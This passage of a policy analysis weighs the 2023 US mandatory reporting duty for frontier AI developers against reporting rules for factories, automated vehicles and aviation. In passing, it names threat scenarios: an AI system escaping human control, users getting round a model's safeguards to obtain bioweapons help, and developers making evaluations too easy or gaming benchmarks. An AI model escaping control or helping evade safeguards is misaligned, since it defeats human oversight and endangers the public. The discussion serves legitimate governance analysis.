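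Polinsky and Shavell noted that the problem would also disappear if the government could perfectly regulate the testing itself, but in practice regulators know too little to do so. They gave the example of American bicycle makers, who had to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. A similar problem could arise with AI. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) raised the concern that developers might make their evaluations too easy so that their models would be less likely to fail. Outside testers might do the same to win business. The government could partly address this by asking about particular tests. In its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, supported the rule overall and suggested several such tests, including studies of how much better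 people plan biological weapons with a model's help than without it.

If a reporting duty discouraged enough testing, m would become negative, and officials would be less likely to learn of a danger than under voluntary sharing.

Companies might also train models just below the compute threshold. This seems unlikely to have been a common response to the order, because a few hundred hours of paperwork is a small burden for a developer that thinks a larger model will be better. ITIF argued for a threshold based on performance instead in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024). That would remove the reason to limit compute, but it could give companies more reason not to test their models, because testing is how they learn what a model can do.

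A subtler risk is that reports falsely reassure officials. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses "safetywashing", in which companies make themselves look safe by disclosing information or meeting formal metrics that do little to improve safety. The paper covers the documents that developers publish with their models, but mandatory reports could mislead officials in the same way. A long report might contain no alarming results because the model is safe, or because the developer never ran the test that would have revealed a problem.

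Finally, someone might steal the reports. Hackers broke into comparable government systems around that time. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT)*, chemical facilities had to submit surveys to an online portal so that the agency could decide which were high-risk. The portal also held their security plans. CISA (2024) told these facilities that an intruder had broken into the system between 23 and 26 January 2024. BIS sent out its AI survey on 26 January. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data, but couldn't rule out unauthorized access to the filings. Even a careful agency also depends on the security of its suppliers. Fortune (2024) reported that a federal review board had blamed "a cascade of errors" by Microsoft for the break-in to Raimondo's email that Mace had cited.

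METR asked BIS to use end-to-end encryption for emailed notices, restrict access to the reports and explain how it would share them. The Chamber wanted the reports exempted from freedom of information requests. A leak could reveal trade secrets, and a detailed account of how a model helps to make a pathogen might also be useful to an attacker. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a leak that did half as much damage as L would cancel the whole benefit on the pessimistic numbers above, but only a sixteenth of it on the optimistic ones. Fear of leaks can also make companies write vaguer reports, which lowers m even if nothing leaks.

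### Two proposals for better reporting

Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, tried to decide who should get which information. They divided the information into three kinds.

- **Development and deployment:** training methods, compute, current and upcoming training runs, and how people use the models. Only governments would receive this commercially sensitive material.
- **Risks and harms:** test results, evidence of dangerous abilities, and safety incidents, including near misses. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive it.
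- **Mitigations:** safeguards, security standards and internal risk management, including cases where these had failed. The same three groups would receive this information.

A developer would have to contribute information to receive any from its competitors. This would reward participation and let developers learn from each other's mistakes without waiting for a regulator to act. Under the 2023 order, by contrast, companies reported only to the government. Kolt and colleagues also suggested that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each receive the information relevant to their work, which would avoid some of the delay of passing everything through BIS.

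They proposed remedies for several of the perverse effects. Reports to other developers could leave out the reporting company's name. Participating companies could receive a safe harbour, meaning legal protection against liability arising from what they disclosed, but would face penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) later proposed a related protection for outside researchers and auditors who test models in good faith, provided they disclose problems responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information.

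Wasil and colleagues started from three emergency scenarios. In the first, an AI system that speeds up AI research escapes human control. In the second, a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights, and users find a cheap way around the model's safeguards and get help with biological weapons.

They considered the order's reporting duty a useful first step but saw an important gap. They thought a company would not have to tell the government if an engineer noticed a dangerous ability during ordinary development rather than in a formal safety test. They proposed relying less on written reports. Officials would interview researchers at the top three to five developers regularly, perhaps every month. The government would staff a hotline with people who could recognise an AI emergency, and place inspectors inside companies, as it already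 does at nuclear plants. An emergency unit would write plans with clear triggers and rehearse them in drills. They also proposed stronger protection for model weights, clearer responsibilities for each agency, and agreements with other countries on how to communicate in a crisis.

Most of this would raise m or r without giving officials any power over a model's release. It would help most in the stolen-weights scenario, where the developer has already decided to pause and mainly needs protection from a foreign state. In the other two scenarios, Wasil and colleagues would use the early warning to exercise a power that the 2023 order did not provide. When an AI system is close to escaping control, they want the government to halt its development within 48 hours. For models that could help make biological weapons, they suggest that the government might prohibit developers from publishing the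 weights.

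## What reporting rules have done in other industries

Several industries have long had rules that make companies disclose dangers without giving officials a new power to stop them. Reported pollution fell sharply after American factories had to disclose it, though it is unclear how much of the fall the reporting caused. Makers of automated vehicles must report crashes to an agency that could already order recalls. Near Washington, pilots warned for years about helicopters flying too close to airliners, but the officials who had the warnings did not act before a collision killed 67 people.

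### Factories and toxic chemicals

The best-known case is the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986. A factory that uses more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year how much it released into the air, water or soil. The law relies on publicity and does not limit the releases. EPA must put the data in a public database, according to GAO's *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), a report by Congress's auditors.

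Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and EPA described the programme as one of the country's most cost-effective tools for protecting health and the environment. But as Bui pointed out in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (2005), researchers can't directly test how factories responded when reporting began, because nobody had tracked these releases before 1987.

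Some of the reported fall came from factories that stopped reporting, not from lower releases. If a factory cuts its use of a chemical from just above the reporting threshold to just below it, it can stop reporting that chemical, and its reported releases drop to zero even though its real releases have hardly changed. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts may have come from factories that stopped reporting in this way. If the same share applied nationally, the real fall would have been about 27% instead of 45%. That is a lower bound because 40% was Bennear's highest figure, and it is rough because Massachusetts may not be typical.

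The figures were also hard to check. Factories often estimated their releases instead of measuring them, and EPA surveyed only about 50 plants to check data quality. Air monitors did not always record drops as large as factories reported. Accuracy may have improved over time, at least for lead. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) tested companies' lead figures for statistical patterns that suggest errors or invention.

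Bui studied petroleum refineries to find out what caused the real part of the fall. She compared refineries in states with and without extra rules on toxic chemicals, and in areas with stricter and looser rules on ordinary air pollutants such as particulates. The refineries had become much cleaner, and they had not done it by switching to unlisted chemicals or making different products. But their toxic releases fell as they spent more on controlling ordinary pollutants, which the government did limit. Bui concluded that much of the improvement was a by-product of the older regulation of ordinary pollutants.

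Bui also questioned whether investors had punished polluters. Earlier studies had found that the share prices of dirtier companies fell when EPA published the data. But those studies treated the companies' price changes as independent, even though EPA had published every company's data on the same day. When Bui corrected for this, she found no significant effect on oil companies' share prices. She thought that if reporting had reduced pollution, it had most likely done so through state and local governments, which could use the data to write stricter rules.

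A study by Kraft, Abel and Stephan, published in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), offers better evidence for public pressure. They looked at 11,353 facilities between 1991 and 1997 and compared states by the ratio of facilities cutting their releases to facilities increasing them. The best predictor of a high ratio was the level of membership in conservation groups. This fits the theory that campaigners used the data to shame polluters. But states with many environmentalists may also regulate more strictly, which would make it hard to separate public pressure from Bui's explanation.

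Reported releases have continued to fall, by 21% between 2014 and 2023 (EPA 2025). Publicity is an even less convincing explanation for this decline. According to EPA's *Trends in Releases*, metal mines contributed most to a 21% fall between 2013 and 2022, by disposing of less waste on land. Electric utilities drove the fall in releases to air. EPA (2025) notes that utilities have to report only if they burn coal or oil, so a utility that switches entirely to natural gas drops out of the inventory, whatever its reason for switching.

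A separate programme for greenhouse gases offers a cleaner comparison, because some companies own both power plants that must report publicly and smaller ones below the cutoff. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, describes research that found these companies reduced the rate of carbon dioxide emissions at their reporting plants, while rates at their smaller plants rose by 25% to 60%. Disclosure changed what companies did, but they responded partly by moving pollution to plants that didn't have to report it.

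### Crashes involving automated vehicles

The closest legal parallel to the AI reporting duty is a June 2021 order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that required companies to report certain crashes. NHTSA relied on an existing power to demand information, much as BIS later did. *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) covered both self-driving vehicles and driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise. It applied to 108 companies, according to Jones Day's *Hands Off No More* (2021).

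NHTSA can also act on the reports it receives. American law already required manufacturers to recall vehicles with defects that pose an unreasonable safety risk, and NHTSA can order a recall if they don't. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that staff use the reports to check whether companies are meeting this obligation. An analyst who sees the same kind of crash several times can open an investigation, and the company knows that it may lead to a recall.

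NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year. It estimates that an analyst can screen three-quarters of them in 15 minutes each, and that the rest take two hours on average. The total is 6,582 hours a year, or about three full-time employees, at a cost of roughly $708,000. This excludes the cost of investigating the crashes that analysts select for a closer look.

The order gave NHTSA information it had lacked. Its older reporting rules covered only some deaths and injuries, required reports only once a quarter, and did not identify vehicles with automated systems. But NHTSA has also found that most companies contact it directly as soon as they learn of a particularly noteworthy crash, before a report is due. Sceptics of the AI reporting duty made the same point about voluntary sharing. The order may add little for the most dramatic crashes, but companies are unlikely to contact a regulator about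 every minor collision, and it can take hundreds of those to reveal a defect.

NHTSA also learned from experience which reporting requirements weren't very useful. It extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five, partly because its own staff often didn't follow up for several days. It stopped asking several companies to report the same crash, because the duplicates had little value and sometimes caused confusion. It also dropped a monthly form for companies with nothing to report, which was similar to the quarterly confirmation that BIS proposed for AI developers. With these and other changes, NHTSA's estimate of the companies' yearly work fell from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

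Nobody has measured how many crashes the order prevented. It applied to all the relevant companies at once, which left no comparison group, and NHTSA's statement doesn't include the number of recalls that began with a report. The dispute has mostly been about cost and detail. When NHTSA asked for comments on extending the order in 2026, it received 14, most of which supported the extension but asked for changes.

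### Confidential reporting in aviation

In aviation, by contrast, pilots and others can report mistakes and close calls confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), NASA runs the system on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation. Pilots can therefore admit an error without reporting it to the agency that could take away their licence.

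The European Union makes some aviation reports compulsory and allows others to be made voluntarily. Its rules protect people from punishment for honest mistakes and require identifying details to be removed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites this as evidence that a legal duty to report can coexist with lenient treatment of the people who report. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that airlines, regulators and accident investigators should be separate organisations, because otherwise airlines tend to suppress reports or regulators use them for political ends.

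It is hard to measure how many accidents confidential reporting has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved over the same period. The evidence for the system is weaker than its reputation suggests. In one recent case, reports clearly failed to prevent an accident.

### Years of warnings near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such accidents, found in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that existing data had shown repeated close encounters there. The helicopter was on an official route that passed under the approach to a runway. At the route's maximum height, a helicopter over the river's east bank would have been about 75 feet below a landing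 airliner.

In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the NTSB's chairwoman, Homendy (2026), told Congress that pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024 through one voluntary programme alone. ABC News reported that pilots had been sending similar warnings to the confidential NASA system for decades. Automatic tracking recorded far more close encounters, 15,214 between October 2021 and December 2024, according to Michigan Public (2025). In 85 of these, coincidentally the same number as the pilot reports, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

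The FAA had people reading reports, but they mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. One of its systems automatically flagged 874 possible risks around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They also didn't normally search pilots' voluntary reports. FlightGlobal reported that Homendy had earlier said the FAA could have used the data on close encounters at any time.

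The information was also scattered. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) listed six systems for reporting incidents and four for tracking aircraft, with different rules about who could see what. The Army did not take part in the main data-sharing programme. Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had set off collision alarms in airliners. One operator that found out changed its procedures without an order from a regulator.

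The FAA also had the legal power to act. After a near-collision in 2013, a group of local air traffic controllers proposed moving or removing the route, but managers never adopted the idea. About six weeks after the crash, the FAA removed that section of the route from its charts. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes the failure to review available data and act on recommendations in the probable cause.

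The case shows that many reports and full authority are not enough if the people reading the reports don't recognise the danger or can't get their managers to act. It can't show how often reporting fails, because when officials read a report and fix the problem, there is usually no crash for investigators to study. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were.

### What the AI duty had in common with these rules

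The success of reporting rules seems to depend mainly on who can see the reports, whether someone competent reads them, and whether anyone has the power and will to respond.

| Rule | Who could see the reports | Who examined them | Power to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Everyone | State regulators, campaigners, investors | State and local pollution rules |
| Automated-vehicle crashes | NHTSA in full, the public in summary | NHTSA analysts | Recalls |
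| Close calls near Washington | The FAA and some airlines, depending on the system | FAA reviewers looking mainly for broken rules | FAA control of helicopter routes |
| AI reporting duty | Government officials | BIS | No clear power to halt a model |

The AI duty could not work as people hoped the Toxics Release Inventory would, because the DPA required BIS to keep the answers confidential. Campaigners couldn't shame a company over test results they hadn't seen, and investors and customers couldn't react to them. Confidentiality also blocked the route that Bui considered most likely, since state legislatures couldn't write rules in response to reports they couldn't see. Defenders of the AI duty therefore can't cite the fall in toxic releases as evidence, even on the most generous reading of it.

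Aviation shows that secret reports can be useful, but its system protects the identity of the person who reports and circulates the lesson to others who might make the same mistake. Under the AI duty, BIS knew which company had reported a problem, and other developers learned nothing from the report. Like aviation's system, the order attached no penalty to an honest report of bad news. That may have encouraged candour, although *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that companies can still under-report if they fear exposing their intellectual property.

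Staffing should have been easier for BIS than for NHTSA, because a few officials could have read every report from 15 companies. Expertise was a harder problem. Anyone trained in road safety can tell fairly quickly whether a crash was serious, but a score on a test of biological knowledge means little to someone who doesn't know how the developer ran the test. Kolt and colleagues wanted any government body that received AI reports to have strong information security, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond, a new combination that they said governments would have to develop. They named the US AI Safety Institute as a key recipient and mentioned BIS only among other relevant bodies.

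The lack of a power to halt models may have been the most serious weakness. NHTSA can respond to a pattern of crashes with a recall, and a state can use pollution data to set an emissions limit. BIS would have had to persuade the developer, stretch an existing law or find another agency that could reduce the danger. Information alone can sometimes be enough, as it was for the helicopter operator that changed its procedures, but that operator had an obvious interest in avoiding a collision and a cheap way to do it. A developer that had spent heavily on a new model would have found it much harder to hold the model back.

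### Where the comparison breaks down

The AI reporting duty covered too few companies for researchers to study it as they studied factories. There was no group of similar developers exempt from reporting, and one company's decision could have changed the whole result. But the small number would have let officials ask each company detailed questions, which EPA could not do with thousands of factories.

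AI also changes faster than the other industries. The Transparency Policy Project notes that factory-by-factory pollution figures for 2004 did not reach the public until April 2006. That delay was long even for chemicals, and a frontier model could become obsolete in the same time. Experts also disagree more about what AI tests should measure than about how to judge a drug trial or an aircraft's airworthiness, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

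A year was also a short time to judge a reporting rule. Researchers widely regard the first year of toxic-release data as unreliable, and NHTSA was still removing unhelpful requirements about four years after its order. Either programme would have looked much less useful than it does now if it had ended after 12 months.

The worst AI harms would be extreme and, with luck, very rare, and this is the hardest difference from other industries to allow for. Close calls between aircraft are common enough for analysts to estimate where a collision is likely before one happens. Officials have no comparable record for a disaster such as a pandemic that someone caused with a model's help. They would have to rely on tests of what a model might enable, with few real events against which to check whether the tests overstated or understated the danger.

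People can also become complacent when disasters are rare. Controllers and helicopter crews near Washington gradually came to rely on pilots seeing and avoiding each other, which seemed safe because it had worked for years. The NTSB concluded that this reliance had made a collision more likely. Officials who read several years of worrying AI test results without a disaster could similarly grow used to them.

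## What companies reported in 2024, and how much of it was new

Officials confirmed that AI developers reported safety-test results, training plans and computing clusters to the government in 2024. They published none of the reports and did not say what they had done with them, so outsiders can judge how much was new only by comparing what the government demanded with what companies already published or had promised to share. By that comparison, the test results overlapped most with what companies shared voluntarily, while the training plans, computing clusters and security details were mostly new.

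### What officials disclosed

BIS sent developers its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a law firm's note published that day, described the aim as giving the government key information about some of the most sensitive projects inside AI companies. At the end of the month, the White House announced that it had compelled developers to report vital information, "especially AI safety test results". The survey had gone out only days earlier, so the announcement probably referred more to the request for information than to any answers from developers.

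Outsiders did not immediately know what form the demand had taken. A law firm writing on Mondaq worked out that the January announcement referred to a mandatory survey only after the Bureau of Industry and Security mentioned one in its proposed rule that September. The bureau's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), called it a "pilot survey".

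In October 2024, on the order's first anniversary, the White House gave the clearest confirmation that companies had complied. It said they had reported to the Commerce Department the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models, and the large computing clusters they possessed. The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) used almost the same words. Officials did not name the companies, say how many had answered, or describe any results.

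In September, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, a wide range for an agency that had been surveying those companies since January. The low end is also hard to reconcile with the October statement, unless the clusters that companies reported were all below the official threshold. BIS may have chosen a wide range to avoid revealing who had answered. The same caution might explain why it cited Epoch AI's public tracking of large models from April 2024, and not its own survey, when it said in the Federal Register that the compute threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use."

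If almost no model in use was above the threshold, it is unclear which models' test results the October statement referred to. Companies may have reported on a few models that had crossed the threshold, or on models still in training. BIS may also have asked about existing models below it, to get a picture of each company's testing. The difference matters because results for models already on sale were the most likely to be public.

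### Clues about the questions

The law firm Wilson Sonsini expected questions under the proposed rule to draw on the January survey. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), whose nearly 400 members include AI developers, gave more specific clues when it commented on the proposed rule and asked BIS for several changes to the questionnaire.

SIIA wanted less emphasis on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment, and more on whether it had the right safeguards. It said questions about external evaluators should reflect what those evaluators actually do, since they are rarely in a position to decide whether a model is suitable for release. It also expected BIS to revise the benchmarks it collected, because companies can game them and the field keeps switching to different ones. SIIA asked for more open-ended answers too, which suggests some questions left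 companies little room to explain.

If SIIA was describing the January survey, BIS had asked for more than test scores. A question about pausing would have been especially useful to officials who could not halt a model, because they could have reminded a developer of the point at which it had said it would stop and asked why it was continuing.

The answers may not have been comparable, though. SIIA noted that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed on principles for measuring training compute only after BIS had sent out the survey. Reported compute depends partly on how a company counts operations. AI chips spend much of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, which BIS proposed in September to count as two operations. A company that counted it as one would report about half as much compute, so a training run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations would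 appear as 0.8 × 10^26 and fall below the threshold.

### Whether officials used the answers

None of the 2024 official statements mentioned above describes an official questioning a developer, warning another agency or changing a policy because of a report. There are only hints that BIS used the answers.

BIS intended to keep companies' answers to the first survey as a baseline. Under the proposed rule, companies that had completed it would have reported only additions and changes. BIS also proposed to raise the minimum network speed for a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, drop the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, and cover biological models in a separate survey. It may have learned from the first survey that the original definitions were poor, but it gave no reason for the changes, and officials could have made the same changes by following the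 technology.

Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary who signed the proposed rule, described a possible use of the answers at a Senate hearing in July 2024. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026), she said BIS's surveys under the DPA were "highly confidential and bespoke" and informed export controls and joint work with other agencies. She was talking about these surveys in general, and neither her opening remarks nor her prepared statement mentioned the AI survey.

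Kendler's testimony also gives some reason to doubt that BIS could make full use of technical answers. She told senators that BIS wanted authority to bring in highly qualified experts temporarily, and in her written statement she asked for money to hire specialists in critical technologies. The agency was stretched. Its budget had stayed at $191 million for two years, while applications for export licences, its main business, had nearly doubled in a decade.

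The lack of any public account of how officials used the reports is weak evidence that they didn't use them, because section 705 of the DPA required BIS to keep the answers confidential. Bayes' rule shows how weak:

**odds of use after silence = odds of use before × P(silence if used) / P(silence if not used)**

Public silence is only weak evidence that officials did not privately press a developer to fix a problem. If they had, they would almost certainly have kept quiet, say with a probability of 90%. If they had not, they would have had nothing to announce, so the probability of silence is 100%. For someone who started out thinking the two equally likely, hearing nothing lowers the chance that officials intervened only from 50% to about 47%.

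Silence is stronger evidence against broader uses. Officials could have said the survey had helped them design an export rule or a defence programme without revealing any company's answers. They also had a reason to advertise success, since the anniversary statement came out days before a presidential election. If officials would have kept quiet about such a use only 40% of the time, the same calculation lowers the chance that there was one from 50% to about 29%. These probabilities are illustrative, but the White House did mention uses elsewhere in the same list. It said the Department of Energy had already used its new tools to test models' risk to nuclear security, but it said only that the government had received the company reports.

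Officials may also have read every report carefully and found nothing that called for action. That would have been a reasonable outcome in a year when few or no finished models exceeded the threshold.

### What companies shared without a legal duty

When BIS sent its survey in January 2024, the main voluntary promise was the White House commitments of July 2023. Companies that signed them had agreed to publish reports on all significant new models, including the safety evaluations they had carried out. But they had to disclose results on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", as quoted by Pistillo and Stix. This exception was sensible, but it allowed companies to withhold the details that officials would most need. The companies also agreed to invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights.

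Companies made a second set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. If they couldn't publish some details, they agreed to share them with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". Pistillo and Stix wrote that the signatories included all the frontier developers of the time. But the promises covered how companies managed risk, not where their computers were or what they planned to train next. Each company could also decide what was appropriate.

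The most substantial voluntary arrangement came in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside the Commerce Department. Officials can learn more from testing than from a report, because they can choose the questions and see the model's answers themselves. By late October the institute had finished testing one advanced model before its release. That month, President Biden made the institute the centre of the government's work on testing advanced models, rather than BIS, which was part of the same department.

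Companies also had their own policies. OpenAI promised scorecards showing a model's risks before and after it added safeguards. Anthropic's updated policy said it would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2, the company's second safety level. Google DeepMind adopted a safety framework in May 2024 but did not expect to put it into practice until early 2025. Pistillo and Stix thought such policies promised significantly more detail about models' capabilities than the law required. This is probably the best evidence for the claim that the reporting duty duplicated voluntary sharing.

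The weakness of these arrangements was timing. Pistillo and Stix found that none of the voluntary frameworks that preceded Seoul required companies to share information about dangerous capabilities before releasing a model. Anthropic published its report on Claude 3 the day it released the model, and OpenAI did the same for o1-preview. But OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and didn't publish the model's system card, which describes its safety tests, until nearly three months later.

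### Testing the claim of duplication

The table compares the main items in section 4.2(a) of the order with what companies were already providing. The last column is a judgement of what the reporting duty likely added, because the companies' answers are confidential.

| What the duty demanded | What companies gave or promised voluntarily | Likely to be new? |
|---|---|---|
| Current and planned training runs | Announcements, when a company chose to make them | Mostly |
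| Security of training and weights | A promise to invest in security, with general descriptions | Mostly |
| Who owned and held the weights | Ownership usually obvious; copies held by partners less so | Partly |
| Red-team results | Public model reports; government tests of two companies' models from August 2024 | Partly |
| Steps taken to meet safety objectives | Model reports and company safety policies | Little |
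| Location and capacity of computing clusters | Occasional announcements | Mostly |

The voluntary commitments did not require companies to tell the government about a model before it existed. Officials could learn something about training plans from the hints companies give when they raise money or announce data centres, but these are much less useful than a description of each large training run. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's complaint about the work involved in reporting supports this, because companies rarely publish the business forecasts the Chamber mentioned.

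A plan doesn't show what a model will be able to do, so it would mainly have helped officials decide when to ask for tests or offer security support.

**Security.** Officials can't tell from a company's promise to invest in security whether it has done enough. From the survey, they could have learned, for example, that one developer let far more employees copy its model weights than its competitors did. Companies had good reasons to keep such details out of public documents, and Anthropic's promise to notify the government applied only once a model had become more dangerous. Officials could also have helped improve security without any power to halt a model, by warning a company about a particular group of hackers or showing it a weakness it had missed.

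The sceptics' case is strongest on test results, because the largest developers were already publishing results for their main models, and after August 2024 the government could test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models itself. If companies answered the survey by copying from documents they had already published, officials learned almost nothing from their answers.

Confidential reports overlapped only partly with public ones. They could include dangerous details that public reports left out, and could cover unreleased models. A survey sent early in 2024 could also add more than one sent late in the year, because the AI Safety Institute had no testing agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic for the first seven months of the reporting duty, from January to August.

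**Computing clusters.** Large data centres are hard to hide, so journalists or local officials often know where they are, but outsiders find it harder to estimate their total computing power. The duty also applied to companies that owned large clusters but did not develop models, whereas the voluntary commitments were about models. A complete list of clusters could have helped officials notice a developer they had overlooked. It would have reduced harm only indirectly, because officials could not tell from a cluster's size whether the models trained on it were safe.

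Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to government testing before release only in 2026, long after OpenAI and Anthropic (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). If BIS surveyed them in 2024, their answers would have covered models that the AI Safety Institute had no agreement to examine. Google and Microsoft had already signed the White House commitments of July 2023, but xAI was not among the nine Seoul signatories that Pistillo and Stix listed as having also done so. xAI is therefore one of the companies most likely to have reported something new under the duty, if BIS surveyed it.

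The reporting duty was less valuable than this comparison suggests if companies privately told officials more than they had publicly promised, and more valuable if they broke their promises. Some voluntary sharing may also have happened because companies knew the government was prepared to use the law. But OpenAI and Anthropic still had testing agreements in 2026, and other companies had joined them, so that kind of cooperation didn't require the reporting duty.

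In the formula introduced earlier, m is how much the duty raised the chance that officials would learn of a dangerous capability in time. Even if the survey gave officials a lot of new information, m could have been low, because the overlap was greatest for test results, which affect m directly. The items most likely to be new, such as plans and cluster locations, affect it only indirectly.

### What the public comments add

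BIS invited comments on the proposed rule until 11 October 2024. Three large industry groups, SIIA, the Chamber and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), asked for less frequent reports. None argued that the government already had the information. SIIA did mention duplication, but it was worried that companies would have to report similar things to several countries.

This is some evidence against the strongest version of the duplication claim, since a trade group that wants less paperwork has good reason to point out that the paperwork is redundant. All three groups also asked BIS to exempt the reports from freedom of information requests, or to clarify that they were exempt, which would have been pointless if the reports contained only published material. But the evidence is limited because BIS had specifically asked about the reporting schedule, data storage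 and thresholds, and the groups mostly answered those questions. Companies can also voluntarily give officials information that they keep from the public.

#### The burden on companies

The industry groups mainly complained about the time required. CCIA said BIS's estimate for quarterly reporting, which comes to 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies, "vastly underestimates" the work. SIIA and the Chamber agreed it was too low, but none of the three gave its own figure. BIS gave no estimate for the 2024 survey.

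Even if the true burden were five times as large, it would be about 1,670 hours a year for each company, less than one full-time job. SIIA also worried about start-ups, but BIS pointed out that only well-resourced technology companies could afford the computing power needed to exceed the thresholds. The financial cost was probably minor. The bigger problem may have been that the hours had to come from the people who test and secure models, since companies have few of them and they have other safety work to do.

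CCIA and SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber wanted them annually. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer follow-up questions, twice as long as BIS had proposed. An annual report would have been adequate for tracking the industry's growth but nearly useless as a warning, since a developer might train, test and release a model between reports.

#### Too much information or too little

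CCIA worried that quarterly reports would force BIS officials to review large amounts of material quickly, and SIIA warned that an "overwhelming volume of data" could make the information less valuable. Both wanted BIS to ask only for what it needed.

Supporters of reporting thought the proposed questions would produce too little detail. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, said a quarterly snapshot would have "limited utility without additional context". Chaudhry wanted companies to include the raw data from red-team tests, results they had discarded as anomalies, and anonymous profiles of the testers. A reassuring result means little if nobody on the red team knew enough biology to recognise dangerous advice. If a model gives dangerous help in two conversations out of 100, its average score may look harmless even though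 an attacker needs only one success.

Chaudhry also wanted companies to report unexpected dangerous capabilities within a week, instead of after a gap of up to 90 days, as the proposed rule allowed. And he wanted an anonymous channel for employees, in case a company's report misrepresented what its researchers had found. Without one, BIS would have had to rely on the company's account unless it used its inspection powers.

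Fifteen companies reporting quarterly would have sent BIS only 60 reports a year. But BIS would have needed experts to interpret raw test data, and Kendler had just told the Senate that the bureau needed more of them. Summaries would have suited its existing staff, but they were also what companies were most likely to publish anyway.

#### Keeping the answers safe

SIIA objected to sending sensitive answers by email. It noted that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate message offers little protection if a hacker can read the whole inbox. It suggested an isolated system that strictly limited who could enter it and what they could copy out. CCIA also wanted a safer method than email, and asked BIS to publish its security rules. Kendler had asked Congress that July for money to modernise BIS's computer systems, partly to make its data servers more secure.

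This concern is more serious for the items that were most likely to be new, because their secrecy made them both valuable to BIS and dangerous to collect. A stolen copy of published test results would do no harm, but a stolen list of every large cluster in the country, with a description of how each developer protected its weights, would be much closer to the target list that Villasenor had warned about.

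#### Objections to the duty itself

Americans for Prosperity (2024) reported that its sister organisation, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, had asked BIS to withdraw the rule entirely as an abuse of the DPA. The foundation had made the same argument in June in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). At a budget hearing that week, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told Raimondo that the companies she wanted reports from had nothing to do with the defence supply chain. Raimondo replied that defence now depended on technologies such as AI, data centres and drones, not only on tanks and missiles.

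In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar argued on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that a compute threshold might miss models that performed well with less compute, and could burden open-source projects. If the threshold did miss such models, the reporting duty would have failed to collect some important new information, even if the largest companies answered fully.

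The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule, saying it would give BIS valuable visibility into the industry, and urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly. Congress also had a practical reason to act, apart from the legal dispute. Kendler had told the Senate that BIS's authority to study American industry under the DPA would expire unless Congress renewed it before 30 September 2025. Even if Trump had kept Biden's order, quarterly reporting would have needed that renewal within its first year.

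## What the government learned from voluntary sharing after the repeal

After the repeal, officials still got early access to models that companies chose to show them, and by May 2026 five leading developers had agreed to government testing. But the government no longer required companies to report on their training plans, security and computing clusters, the information they were least likely to volunteer. The voluntary arrangements of 2026 restored little of that reporting.

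### The repeal as a natural experiment

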